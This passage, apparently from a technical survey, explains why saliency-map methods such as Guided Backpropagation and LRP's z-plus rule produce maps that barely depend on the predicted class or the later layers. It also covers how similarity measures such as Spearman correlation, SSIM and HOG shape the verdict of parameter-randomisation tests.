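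The second reason is that trained filters cover only some of the possible directions, so a patch to which none of them responds disappears from the map. Nie and colleagues call the region of such patches a "dead zone". The filters in a trained first layer respond mostly to edges, so flat patches tend to fall into it. Removing (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from the two-pixel example leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, so neither responds to a flat patch. Guided Backpropagation then returns nothing for the flat areas and (−1, 1) for the patch that straddles the jump, as in the third row.

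The last row is for a one-dimensional version of the toy network of Adebayo and colleagues, which sums the ReLU outputs of a single filter, here (4, −2, −1). The filter's response is 1 in the dark area and 3 in the bright area. At the two positions next to the jump it is −1 and −5, so the ReLUs switch off there. In flat areas, all three weights count towards a pixel's slope, which is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. For the first bright pixel, only the weight 4 is left, and the dark pixel two places from the jump loses the 4, which leaves −2 − 1 = −3.

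In this network, Guided Backpropagation gives the same map as the gradient. Every output weight is +1, so no negative signals reach the ReLUs and there is nothing to block. DeconvNet ignores the state of the ReLUs and gives every pixel a score of 1, with no outline. The outline in the last row correctly shows the slopes, while the one in the third row marks the same edge even though that network's output is always zero.

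### From random to trained networks

The dead zones explain why a trained network's map shows edges, but not why the map is nearly the same for every class. To explain that, Nie and colleagues picked two neurons at random from VGG-16's first fully connected layer, which follows the convolutional layers. The weights leading into the two neurons had very similar distributions, both roughly normal with a small spread. They infer that Guided Backpropagation gives almost the same map for every neuron in this layer, and that this map, written F(x), is the image as filtered by the convolutional layers.

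The map for a class is then a weighted average of the maps for these neurons. Guided Backpropagation makes all the weights positive or zero, and an average of identical maps is the same map whatever the weights are. The class affects only the weights, so it does not affect the map. With the gradient, some weights are positive and others negative, so what the neurons' maps have in common can cancel, and the differences between them remain visible.

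This step is less secure than the theorem. Two neurons whose weight histograms have the same shape have similar collections of weights, but they may attach those weights to different features. One could be strongly connected to beaks and the other to wheels. The inference assumes that such differences average out over a great many connections, and two neurons from one network are weak evidence for that. The case for trained networks therefore depends mostly on experiments.

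### What changes the map in a trained network

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, found the same behaviour two years before the theorem. They treated a backward pass as a function of the neuron where it starts and the information it uses from the forward pass, which is the on-off pattern of the ReLUs and the pooling switches. They kept this information fixed and started from the most active neuron, a random neuron, or a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The resulting images hardly changed, especially when the pass started in a deep layer, both for DeconvNet and for a hybrid with the same ReLU rule as Guided Backpropagation.

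The borrowed information reveals a lot about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare it to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. If the strengths of the waves are random but their positions are correct, the picture's outlines are still visible. They also tried eight combinations of rules for ReLUs and pooling, and found that only those that applied a ReLU in the backward pass recovered the edges in the image.

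Mahendran and Vedaldi report that the plain gradient, too, depended little on the starting neuron. That seems to contradict Nie and colleagues, who found it very sensitive to the class. The two groups may have been looking at different things. A fuzzy gradient map can stay on the same object while the scores of its individual pixels change completely. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye which object stood out, whereas Nie and colleagues also measured the difference pixel by pixel.

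For that measurement, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images, chose two classes at random for each and computed the distance between the maps for those classes. On average, the distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in a trained VGG-16 and in a random one. A large distance alone doesn't show that a method is good, since two patterns of pure noise are also far apart. But the gradient gives the true slopes, so its large distances show that the two logits responded differently to the pixels. If Guided Backpropagation's maps measured sensitivity, they would have differed as well.

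Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda, by an amount too small to notice, so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same. One would expect this of a reconstruction, because the image had barely changed. Those two maps would not have helped an engineer find out why the classification changed. This is a single picture, but it agrees with the result for the 10,000.

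In the most informative experiment, they trained only part of the network. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more of the convolutional layers, Guided Backpropagation removed more and more of the background. Once the trained weights reached the eleventh of the thirteen convolutional layers, loading the rest made almost no difference. They then did the reverse, randomising a single layer and keeping the others trained:

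| Layer with random weights | Guided Backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Blurry |
| Fifth convolutional layer | Sharp, with much of the background |
| Eleventh convolutional layer | Sharp, without the background |

So the map depends on the network's learned weights, mainly those in its early convolutional layers. This agrees with the corrected results of the parameter test and contradicts the original report that the maps never change.

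It also means that Nie and colleagues go too far when they write that the method is doing "nothing but (partial) image recovery" and is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. The convolutional layers that remove the background also supply the features for the decision. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the maps to separate foreground objects from their background in 4,276 ImageNet images. With AlexNet, a small network, the hybrid's overlap with the annotated objects was 55.6%, close to the gradient's 57.1% and well above the 46.3% of a fixed blob in the middle of the picture. A plain copy of the image would not obviously have scored this well. The map contains information about which parts of the image pass through the network's filters, but very little about how the last layers use them.

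It is less clear how far this extends beyond VGG-16. Nie and colleagues obtained similar pictures from ResNet-50, apart from a grid-like texture that they tentatively attribute to its skip connections, which carry signals past some layers. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) doesn't use saliency maps, but it compares how well patches of a layer's input can be recovered from trained and random convolutional layers, and finds that the difference varies between models. The amount of filtering that training adds may well vary too.

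### The limits of judging by eye

Nie and colleagues compared Guided Backpropagation's maps with the output of a simple edge detector, which takes each pixel and subtracts the one to its left. At first glance, the results were very similar. The main difference was that Guided Backpropagation also removed some of the background.

Adebayo and colleagues also examined the resemblance by multiplying a photograph by the output of an edge detector, which blacked out everything except the edges, and computing saliency maps for the result. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much like those for the full photograph. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, because a person who already knows the predicted class is likely to read the highlighted edges as the reason for it.

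But the eye can also be too suspicious. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced a method called SEAMS in July 2026. It searches for a small part of the image that is sufficient to preserve the network's output, filling in the rest with blurred and distorted versions of the same image. They noticed that the resulting masks can resemble the output of an edge detector, and so they ran a parameter test on 100 ImageNet images, randomising all the weights at once. They measured agreement by the correlation between the masks and by their overlap, which is the area that both masks select divided by the area that at least one selects. Two other comparisons from the same paper help to put the numbers in perspective:

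| Masks compared | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network and fully random network | 0.278 | 0.042 |
| Repeated runs on the same trained network | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Two trained networks of different architecture | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

Randomisation changed the masks far more than repeating the search, and at least about as much as switching architectures. The network's weights largely determine which edges the masks contain, even though the masks may look like edge maps.

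This is good evidence against the suspicion that SEAMS merely detects edges. It doesn't rule out the fault of Guided Backpropagation, whose map also changes when the whole network is random, because the background comes back. Detecting that fault requires randomising only the last layers or asking about a different class. Trędowicz and colleagues give one example of the latter, a photograph of a sundae to which the network assigned a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The mask selected the white scoop at the bottom of the glass when they asked about ice cream, and the brown drizzle on top when they asked about chocolate sauce.

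## Why some relevance-propagation rules lose the last layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can use several rules to carry a logit back to the pixels, and some respond to the last layers much more than others. The basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input in many networks. The z-plus rule uses only positive contributions, and its maps barely change when you randomise the last layers or choose a different class to explain. The cause is repeated averaging, which Sixt and colleagues analysed with a theorem about products of matrices. Guided Backpropagation also loses information from the last layers, but it does so by setting negative signals to zero.

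### Passing relevance back through one layer

LRP treats the logit of the chosen class as relevance to distribute. It divides the logit among the output neuron's inputs, then divides each input's share among that neuron's own inputs, and so on back to the pixels. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes this as a conservation principle, by which the contributions of the neurons in each layer add up to the logit. In practice, the biases absorb some of the relevance.

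The contribution of input i to neuron j is aᵢwᵢⱼ, the input's activation times the weight between them. Under the basic rule, each input's share is its contribution divided by the sum of all contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5), the features contribute 3 and 5. The first gets 3/8 of the total relevance of 8 and the second gets 5/8, so the map is (3, 5), the same as gradient times input.

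The basic rule and gradient × input agree in every network that contains only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. At the output, the relevance is the logit and the gradient is 1, so Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and gⱼ is the gradient of the logit with respect to it. If this relation holds throughout a layer, it also holds in the layer below. The rule divides each Rⱼ by a denominator that, if it includes the bias, equals aⱼ for every active neuron, which leaves gⱼ. Input i then receives aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, summed over the active neurons, and by the chain rule that sum is gᵢ. The same step repeats down to the pixels. Sixt and colleagues therefore classify the basic rule as a gradient method.

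Its weakness is the denominator. If a neuron receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, their sum is 0.1 and the shares are 100 and −99. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator to dampen such cases. The alpha-beta rule avoids them by dividing positive and negative contributions by separate totals:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · [aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ[aₖwₖⱼ]⁺ − β · [aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁻ / Σₖ[aₖwₖⱼ]⁻) · Rⱼ

Here [u]⁺ is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise, and [u]⁻ is the size of u if u is negative and 0 otherwise. Setting α − β = 1 preserves the total. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative part and leaves the z-plus rule. The gamma rule is a compromise that multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ and then computes shares as in the basic rule.

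The following table applies the rules to a neuron with a relevance of 6 and three inputs that contribute 6, 2 and −2:

| Rule | Contribution 6 | Contribution 2 | Contribution −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 5.14 | 1.71 | −0.86 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 9 | 3 | −6 |
| Z-plus | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 6, apart from rounding. Conservation therefore can't settle which rule is right.

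Researchers arrived at the z-plus rule in several ways. Montavon and colleagues derived it in 2017 as part of Deep Taylor Decomposition, which approximates each neuron's relevance by a linear function of its inputs. For the pixels, which do not come out of a ReLU, they use other rules that also give only non-negative scores. Excitation Backprop, another attribution method, uses the same rule but interprets each input's share of the relevance as a probability. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the rule as a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. A walker starts at the logit and moves from each neuron to one of its inputs, with a probability equal to that input's share. The map gives the probability of ending at each pixel. After enough steps, the walker's position may depend very little on where the walk began.

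### How the starting class drops out

The shares in a layer form a matrix, with one column for each neuron that passes relevance back. The backward pass multiplies these matrices together and applies the product to the starting relevance. For a given image and network, the choice of class affects only the starting relevance. Under the z-plus rule, the matrices have no negative entries.

Suppose three layers have the same matrix, with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and two classes start with relevances (1, 0) and (0, 1):

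| Layers passed | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The vectors for the two classes start at a right angle, but the final maps are almost the same.

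The two maps converge faster when the columns overlap more. Here the columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 in common, so each layer reduces the gap between the maps to 0.2 of its previous size. More generally, if every column sums to one and any two columns have at least δ in common, each layer reduces the gap between two relevance vectors with the same total to at most 1 − δ of its previous size.

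Sixt and colleagues prove a version for matrices whose columns need not sum to one. They take an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of limited size, none with a column of zeros, and assume that the sequence approaches a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product of the sequence tends to a matrix of rank one. All columns of such a matrix are multiples of a single vector c, so multiplying it by any starting relevance gives a multiple of c. The columns of the product span a cone, and each further matrix narrows the cone toward a single direction.

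The condition about right angles excludes layers that don't mix their signals. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if no row has a non-zero entry in both, so the two neurons pass relevance to separate inputs. The simplest example is the identity matrix, which has no negative entries but keeps (1, 0) and (0, 1) apart however many times it is applied.

Fully connected layers meet the conditions easily, because each neuron receives all of the layer's inputs. In a convolutional layer, neurons at distant positions share no inputs. If the filters cover a single position, convergence happens only within each position. The mixture of features there becomes the same for every class, but the amount of relevance can still vary between positions. Larger filters gradually mix the positions, though more slowly than fully connected layers do.

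A theorem about infinite sequences does not show that 16 layers are enough for convergence, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, treating each filter as covering one position. The non-negative chains converged exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, the columns pointed in the same direction to within the computer's rounding error, even when half of the entries were zero. Trained layers may mix less evenly than random ones, so the simulation makes fast convergence plausible but can't replace measurements on real networks.

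After complete convergence, only the map's total still depends on the class. If the cat's logit is 12 and the dog's is 6, the cat's map has the same pattern as the dog's but twice the total. Software usually rescales each map before displaying it, which removes this difference. If randomising the last layer makes the logit negative, the map's sign flips but its pattern stays the same. To allow for this, Sixt and colleagues also compared the original maps with sign-reversed versions of the maps produced after randomisation, and reported the higher of the two similarities.

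### What negative shares change

A matrix with negative entries can keep the classes apart. One example is the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Three such layers turn (1, 0) into (−0.936, 0.352) and (0, 1) into (−0.352, −0.936), which are still at a right angle.

But negative entries don't guarantee this. Three layers with rows (0.6, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.6) turn the same starting relevances into (0.504, −0.496) and (−0.496, 0.504). These vectors point in almost opposite directions, so the maps for the two classes have almost the same pattern with the signs reversed. Negative entries help only if they prevent one direction from dominating the product.

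The theorem therefore doesn't cover the alpha-beta rule with β above zero, so its behavior has to be tested experimentally. Sixt and colleagues found that the rule still converges with the most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Giving more weight to negative contributions thus preserves more class information but makes the maps noisier and harder to read.

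### Measurements on three networks

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which classify ImageNet photographs. They also tested a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, which classifies the tiny images of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. All the results come from 200 validation images.

One experiment tested class sensitivity, which is whether a method's map changes when it is computed for a different class. The experiment used SSIM to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The similarity was very close to 1 for the converging methods, which include the z-plus rule, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. The same two groups appeared in the parameter test, where the converging methods' maps stayed nearly the same even after some of the convolutional layers were given random weights.

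The random-class result is the more direct evidence because the network keeps its trained weights, so LRP researchers' objections to comparing it with a randomised network don't apply. Still, some similarity between the maps is legitimate. If a photograph shows only a dog, the logits for "dog" and "volcano" may both depend mainly on the dog's pixels. A photograph of a cat and a dog is a better test. The z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 looked the same for such a photograph, so they couldn't show a user where the network saw the cat rather than the dog. After scaling both maps to run from 0 to 1, Sixt and colleagues measured a difference between them of only 0.000371 in the L1 norm, which is based on absolute differences.

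In another experiment, Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence directly. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both back through the network, and computed their cosine similarity at each layer. This measure, which they call cosine similarity convergence, shows where in the network the starting relevance stops mattering, which a comparison of finished maps can't show. They used five random vectors per image, or 1,000 in total.

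The similarity rose to at least 0.99 for all the methods that modify the backward pass except the basic LRP rule, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, the alpha-beta rule with α = 5. The z-plus rule was among the fastest to converge. On the small network, its median similarity was within one millionth of 1, so even six layers can be enough for convergence.

Other researchers had noticed before 2020 that some of these maps were insensitive to the class, but they mostly proposed repairs. Sixt and colleagues suggest three reasons the problem did not attract more attention. Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so it is easy to blame the network when a map looks odd. Pictures in the standard datasets typically contain a single object, so a method that marks the same object for every class seems to work. And in some applications, such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, a map that ignores the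 later layers may do little harm.

### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference, such as a black or blurred image, and passes differences back through the network in place of slopes. Like the alpha-beta rule, it treats positive and negative contributions separately. Unlike the z-plus rule, it lets them affect each other. For the inputs that are higher than in the reference, it computes

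r⁺(lower layer) = W⁺ᵀ r⁺(upper layer) + W⁻ᵀ r⁻(upper layer)

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, and r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores for positive and negative changes. An analogous formula applies to inputs that are lower than in the reference. The two terms on the right can have opposite signs and cancel, as they do in an ordinary gradient.

To find out whether this mixing was the reason for DeepLIFT's success, Sixt and colleagues removed it. In their altered version, positive scores pass only through positive weights and negative scores only through negative weights. The first chain consists of non-negative matrices, so it converges. The second consists of matrices without positive entries, but multiplying two of these gives a non-negative matrix, so it converges as well. The altered DeepLIFT was one of the fastest-converging methods in the experiment. (On ResNet-50,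 numerical problems spoiled its results for the first layers.)

This is good evidence for the explanation, because the altered version kept DeepLIFT's reference image and separate scores and lost only the mixing. It shows why DeepLIFT's maps respond to the later layers, but not that the maps are correct.

### PatternNet and the signal in the data

PatternNet was built for a different purpose, which makes its convergence harder to judge. Kindermans and colleagues based it on the observation that a network's weights don't necessarily point to the signal in its input. Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus noise, and a second pixel contains only the same noise. A network can recover the signal by subtracting the second pixel from the first, using the weights (1, −1), so the second pixel has a large weight even though it contains no signal.

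PatternNet therefore replaces each weight vector w with a pattern a, which estimates the direction of the signal from the way the inputs vary together:

a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

C is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. If the signal and noise in the two-pixel example are independent and equally strong, the formula gives (1, 0), which correctly marks only the first pixel.

But multiplying by C also pulls every vector towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 4 and 1. The weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their patterns, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.2), have a cosine similarity of 0.88. Sixt and colleagues point out that this multiplication is one step of power iteration, a standard procedure for finding the dominant direction of a matrix. In almost all of VGG-16's layers, the dominant direction of the pattern matrix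 was more than six times as strong as the next one, so a chain of these matrices converges quickly towards a single direction.

Sixt and colleagues grant that PatternNet may be meant to do this. If it is meant to estimate the signal in the data, it might even be desirable for all starting points to lead to the same direction. But a map of that signal shows little about how the network uses it.

The defence is weaker for PatternAttribution, a related method that multiplies the patterns by the weights and is meant to attribute the output. It also converged, though more slowly, and randomizing the last layer sometimes changed only the sign of its maps. Sixt and colleagues have no proof that it must converge, and their analysis of why it does relies on a single set of patterns.

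### Composite rules and contrastive maps

LRP researchers seldom recommend using the z-plus rule throughout a network. They combine rules, typically applying the basic rule to the fully connected layers at the end and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues reported in 2019 that such combinations were more sensitive to the class.

Sixt and colleagues confirm part of this on VGG-16. The composite's maps changed when they randomised the weights, and the cosine similarity stayed low in the three fully connected layers, then began to rise where the alpha-beta rule started to apply. They conclude that the fully connected layers can make whole regions of the map brighter or darker but can't change which details stand out within a region.

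A composite map is enough for some questions. It could shift from the cat to the dog when the user asks about the dog, which a map made with the z-plus rule alone failed to do. But the map's fine detail is not good evidence that the network recognised the cat by its ears.

The composite helps less on ResNet-50. This network has only one fully connected layer, preceded by an average over all positions, so the alpha-beta rule starts almost at the output. The last convolutional layers work on a 7-by-7 grid, where a few successive 3-by-3 filters connect every position to every other. Sixt and colleagues found that the maps still converged across the whole image.

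Later recipes keep more of the negative contributions. For VGG-16, Binder and colleagues use the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, with γ varying from 1.0 to 0.01. When γ is small, the gamma rule is close to the basic rule, and the theorem about non-negative matrices does not apply.

In their occlusion experiments, Binder and colleagues also set β separately for each neuron, so that β/(1 + β) equals the ratio of its negative to its positive contributions. For the neuron in the table above, the ratio is 2/8, which gives β = 1/3 and α = 4/3. The resulting relevances are 6, 2 and −2, exactly as under the basic rule. The two rules agree for every active neuron, except where β is capped at 3 to prevent extreme shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If this version of LRP does well in an occlusion test, that is evidence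 for a stabilised form of gradient times input, not for the z-plus rule.

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP in 2018 because they had also noticed the lack of class sensitivity. The method computes one z-plus map for the chosen class and one for all the other classes, scales both to the same total, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive part. In the three-layer example, subtracting (0.496, 0.504) from (0.504, 0.496) gives (0.008, −0.008). This removes the pattern common to both maps, so the first feature stands out for the first class.

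Sixt and colleagues reply that the subtraction does not remove the underlying convergence. It enlarges any remaining difference, but the layers may already have merged differences that the user needs to tell apart. Suppose a layer passes the relevance of three classes to three pixels in shares of (7, 4, 1), (4, 4, 4) and (1, 4, 7) twelfths. Subtracting the second map from the first gives (3, 0, −3) twelfths, and so does subtracting the third from the second. The user would then see the same picture for "why the first class rather than the second" and "why the second rather than the third".

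Contrastive Excitation Backprop does a similar subtraction in the last layer, taking the shares for the negative weights away from those for the positive weights. This introduces negative entries into one matrix and makes the maps more sensitive to the class. Sixt and colleagues expect the benefit to disappear in a network with more fully connected layers, because the remaining matrices are still non-negative.

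### SplitLRP and a network without negative weights

A method from January 2026 runs into the same problem in a new form. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks that have no negative weights. The rewriting relies on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

and leaves the predictions unchanged. SplitLRP then applies the epsilon rule to the rewritten network. This rule normally allows negative shares, but here all the weights are non-negative, and so the shares are too, as long as the activations are not negative.

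Zimmermann and Loho randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, which are the fully connected ones, and compared the maps by their pixel rankings and by histograms of their edge directions:

| Method | Spearman correlation | Edge histogram correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 0.998 |
| DeconvNet | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.274 | 0.365 |
| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.313 |

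SplitLRP's pixel rankings were practically the same before and after. Only SSIM registered a change, with values between 0.45 and 0.56.

Zimmermann and Loho attribute the loss of the last layers to the non-negative weights, which make the gradients explode so that changes in those layers have little effect. But they also note that LRP rescales the relevance at every layer, so the size of the gradients can't be the whole explanation. Convergence to a common direction explains the result more directly.

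Their other methods support this reading. SplitGrad and SplitCAM use the same rewritten network but subtract a large common term from the gradients at each layer, which allows negative values to return. The Spearman correlations for these two methods ranged from 0.10 to 0.73, so the last three layers clearly affected the maps.

SplitLRP nevertheless did well at finding objects. With one version of it, the highest-scoring pixel fell on the labelled object in 87% of the test images, against 68% for the better of two versions of the gamma rule. When each image has only one labelled object, this kind of test can't show whether a map depends on the class, because a map that marks the object for every class would get the same score.

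### Relevance propagation in transformers

Researchers now also use LRP on transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses an adapted version called AttnLRP to score the tokens a model processes. Transformers need special rules because their attention layers calculate some of their weights from the input. Versions of LRP differ considerably, so a result for one may not hold for another. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations applied the rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks.

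*Playing the Network Backward* reports a parameter-randomisation test on ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. One method tested holds the attention weights fixed at their values for the given image and uses the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. With the whole network randomised, its maps still had an absolute Spearman correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested.

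A correlation of 0.454 is far below that of the z-plus rule's near-identical maps, and it may not be caused by convergence. The epsilon rule kept a correlation of 0.341 in the same test on VGG-16, although it is close to gradient times input, which does not converge. The similarity there may come from the image, which is a factor in both maps. Randomising only the last layers of a transformer, or computing the map for a different class, would test whether the alpha-beta rule loses those layers.

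The same experiment also compared the routes by which relevance travels through the network, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two networks distribute relevance over their routes identically and 1 if they have no route in common. The distance rose sharply as soon as the first layer was random, even where the maps stayed similar. This fits the random-walk picture, in which walkers can take different routes and still end up in much the same places. But the distance rises very easily, and on VGG-16 it was already at its maximum for two photographs of the same class in the same trained network, so a high value there is little evidence of an effect of randomisation.

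## How the choice of similarity measure affects the verdict

In a parameter test, the experimenter has to judge how alike two maps are, and different similarity measures can give very different answers for the same pair. With SplitLRP, for example, randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 left the Spearman correlation close to 1 but roughly halved the SSIM. The method seems to ignore those layers if judged by the correlation, but randomising them seems to have a sizeable effect if judged by the SSIM.

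### What the measures compare

The Spearman correlation compares rankings. It replaces each score by its rank within its own map and measures how well the ranks match. For n scores without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. The sizes of the scores don't matter, so (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 900) have a correlation of 1.

SSIM compares small windows at the same position in both maps and averages the results over all positions. Adebayo and colleagues used windows of 5 by 5 pixels. For one window of maps A and B, the formula is

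SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the mean score in the window, σ² the variance and σ_AB the covariance. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that depend on the range of the scores. SSIM responds to the sizes of the scores as well as their order, which is probably how SplitLRP's maps could keep their ranking and still lose about half of their SSIM.

The histogram-of-gradients (HOG) correlation compares edges. Here, "gradients" means changes in brightness across the map, not derivatives of a logit. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, measured the edge strength in each direction within each cell, and correlated the two maps' results. An edge can move slightly within its cell without changing the score much.

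For maps with positive and negative scores, a lot depends on whether the experimenter takes absolute values first. Suppose randomisation reverses two of the three slopes in this example:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 10 | −1 | 0.1 |
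| Gradient times input, random network | −10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Counting from the lowest score, the ranks are (3, 1, 2) for the trained network and (1, 3, 2) for the random one. The squared differences sum to 8, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 48/24 = −1, the lowest possible value. With absolute values, both maps become (10, 1, 0.1) and the correlation is 1, the highest possible value.

The signed result is the relevant one for gradient times input, because the first feature went from the strongest evidence for the class to the strongest evidence against it. Signs matter less for the plain gradient, because a negative slope means that darkening the pixel would raise the logit, which doesn't make the pixel evidence against the class.

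Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and the HOG correlation on signed maps, but both measures can still miss a sign reversal. Their HOG software treats opposite directions as the same, so a map and its negative have identical histograms. SSIM multiplies a factor that compares means by one that compares variation, and if both are negative, the product is positive. For example, if every score in a window with mean 0.5 and variance 0.04 changes sign, the factors are about −0.998 and −0.914, using the usual constants for scores between −1 and 1 (C₁ = 0.0004 and C₂ = 0.0036). SSIM is then about 0.91, close to the value of 1 for identical windows.

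### The dispute over Integrated Gradients

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the parameter test in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They used 200 images per dataset and measured similarity only by Spearman correlation. They reported that random networks give maps "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks, even with Integrated Gradients. They conjectured that the maps mostly reflect low-level features, which depend heavily on the architecture.

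In *A Note About*, a reply from June 2018, Sundararajan and Taly blamed the analysis for the result. They had a stake in the matter, as two of the three researchers who introduced Integrated Gradients. They discussed only that method and the MNIST digits, and objected that the workshop paper had ignored the signs of the scores and counted pixels whose score is zero by definition.

Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets a score of zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Once the experimenter takes absolute values, these pixels are at the bottom of both rankings, so the rankings agree about most of the image before the network has had any influence. If a fraction p of the scores are shared zeros and the remaining positive scores are unrelated,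 the Spearman correlation for a large image is approximately

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This is 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8. In a simulation, Sundararajan and Taly also found that the correlation exceeded 0.8 when half of the scores were zero. One would therefore expect a correlation near 1 on MNIST from almost any two networks.

They then repeated the cascade on 50 MNIST images and compared three ways of computing the correlation:

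| Pixels | Scores | Spearman correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| All | Absolute | Nearly 1 |
| Non-zero in the image | Absolute | About 0.4 |
| All | Signed | 0 |

Sundararajan and Taly blame both choices, but the last row shows that restoring the signs is enough to stop the zeros from raising the correlation. In a signed ranking, the zeros lie between the positive and negative scores.

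The 0.4 in the middle row comes from the image. Even if the gradients are random, a bright pixel tends to have a larger product than a dim one. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images by random vectors and compared the absolute values, the average correlation was 0.424.

They also showed positive and negative scores separately. Parts of an "8" now switched from positive to negative as they randomised the network, and the scores no longer followed whole strokes. Rescaling each map had also hidden that its total fell towards zero. This fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the random weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01. Larger random weights could have produced large logits and therefore large totals.

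Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the workshop paper had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues accepted enough of the criticism to report both signed and absolute correlations in their NeurIPS paper later that year. On Inception v3, the signed curve for Integrated Gradients coincided with those for the gradient and gradient times input. The NeurIPS paper replaced the workshop paper's blanket claim with a mixed result for Integrated Gradients.

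### A fixed image times random numbers

In the NeurIPS paper, Adebayo and colleagues also sought to explain why the bird remained visible in maps whose signed correlation was zero. They took ImageNet images and, for each one, drew two random vectors, with one number per feature, to represent the gradients of two unrelated networks. They multiplied the image by each vector, feature by feature, and compared the two products using all their similarity measures. The image dominated the products even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods close to gradient times input "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradients are noisy.

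This is true of the sizes of the scores, which reveal a lot about the image, but not of their signs, which depend entirely on the random vector. If the random numbers are as often negative as positive, any pixel is as likely to change sign as to keep it, so the expected signed correlation is zero. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, likewise found that the input factor carries the input's patterns into the map whatever the weights are.

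For Integrated Gradients, the problem was mainly how the maps were displayed and the use of absolute values. The map for the random network was not wrong, since bright pixels tend to contribute more to a random function when the baseline is black. But a heatmap of absolute values hides the signs of the attributions, which change most with the weights.

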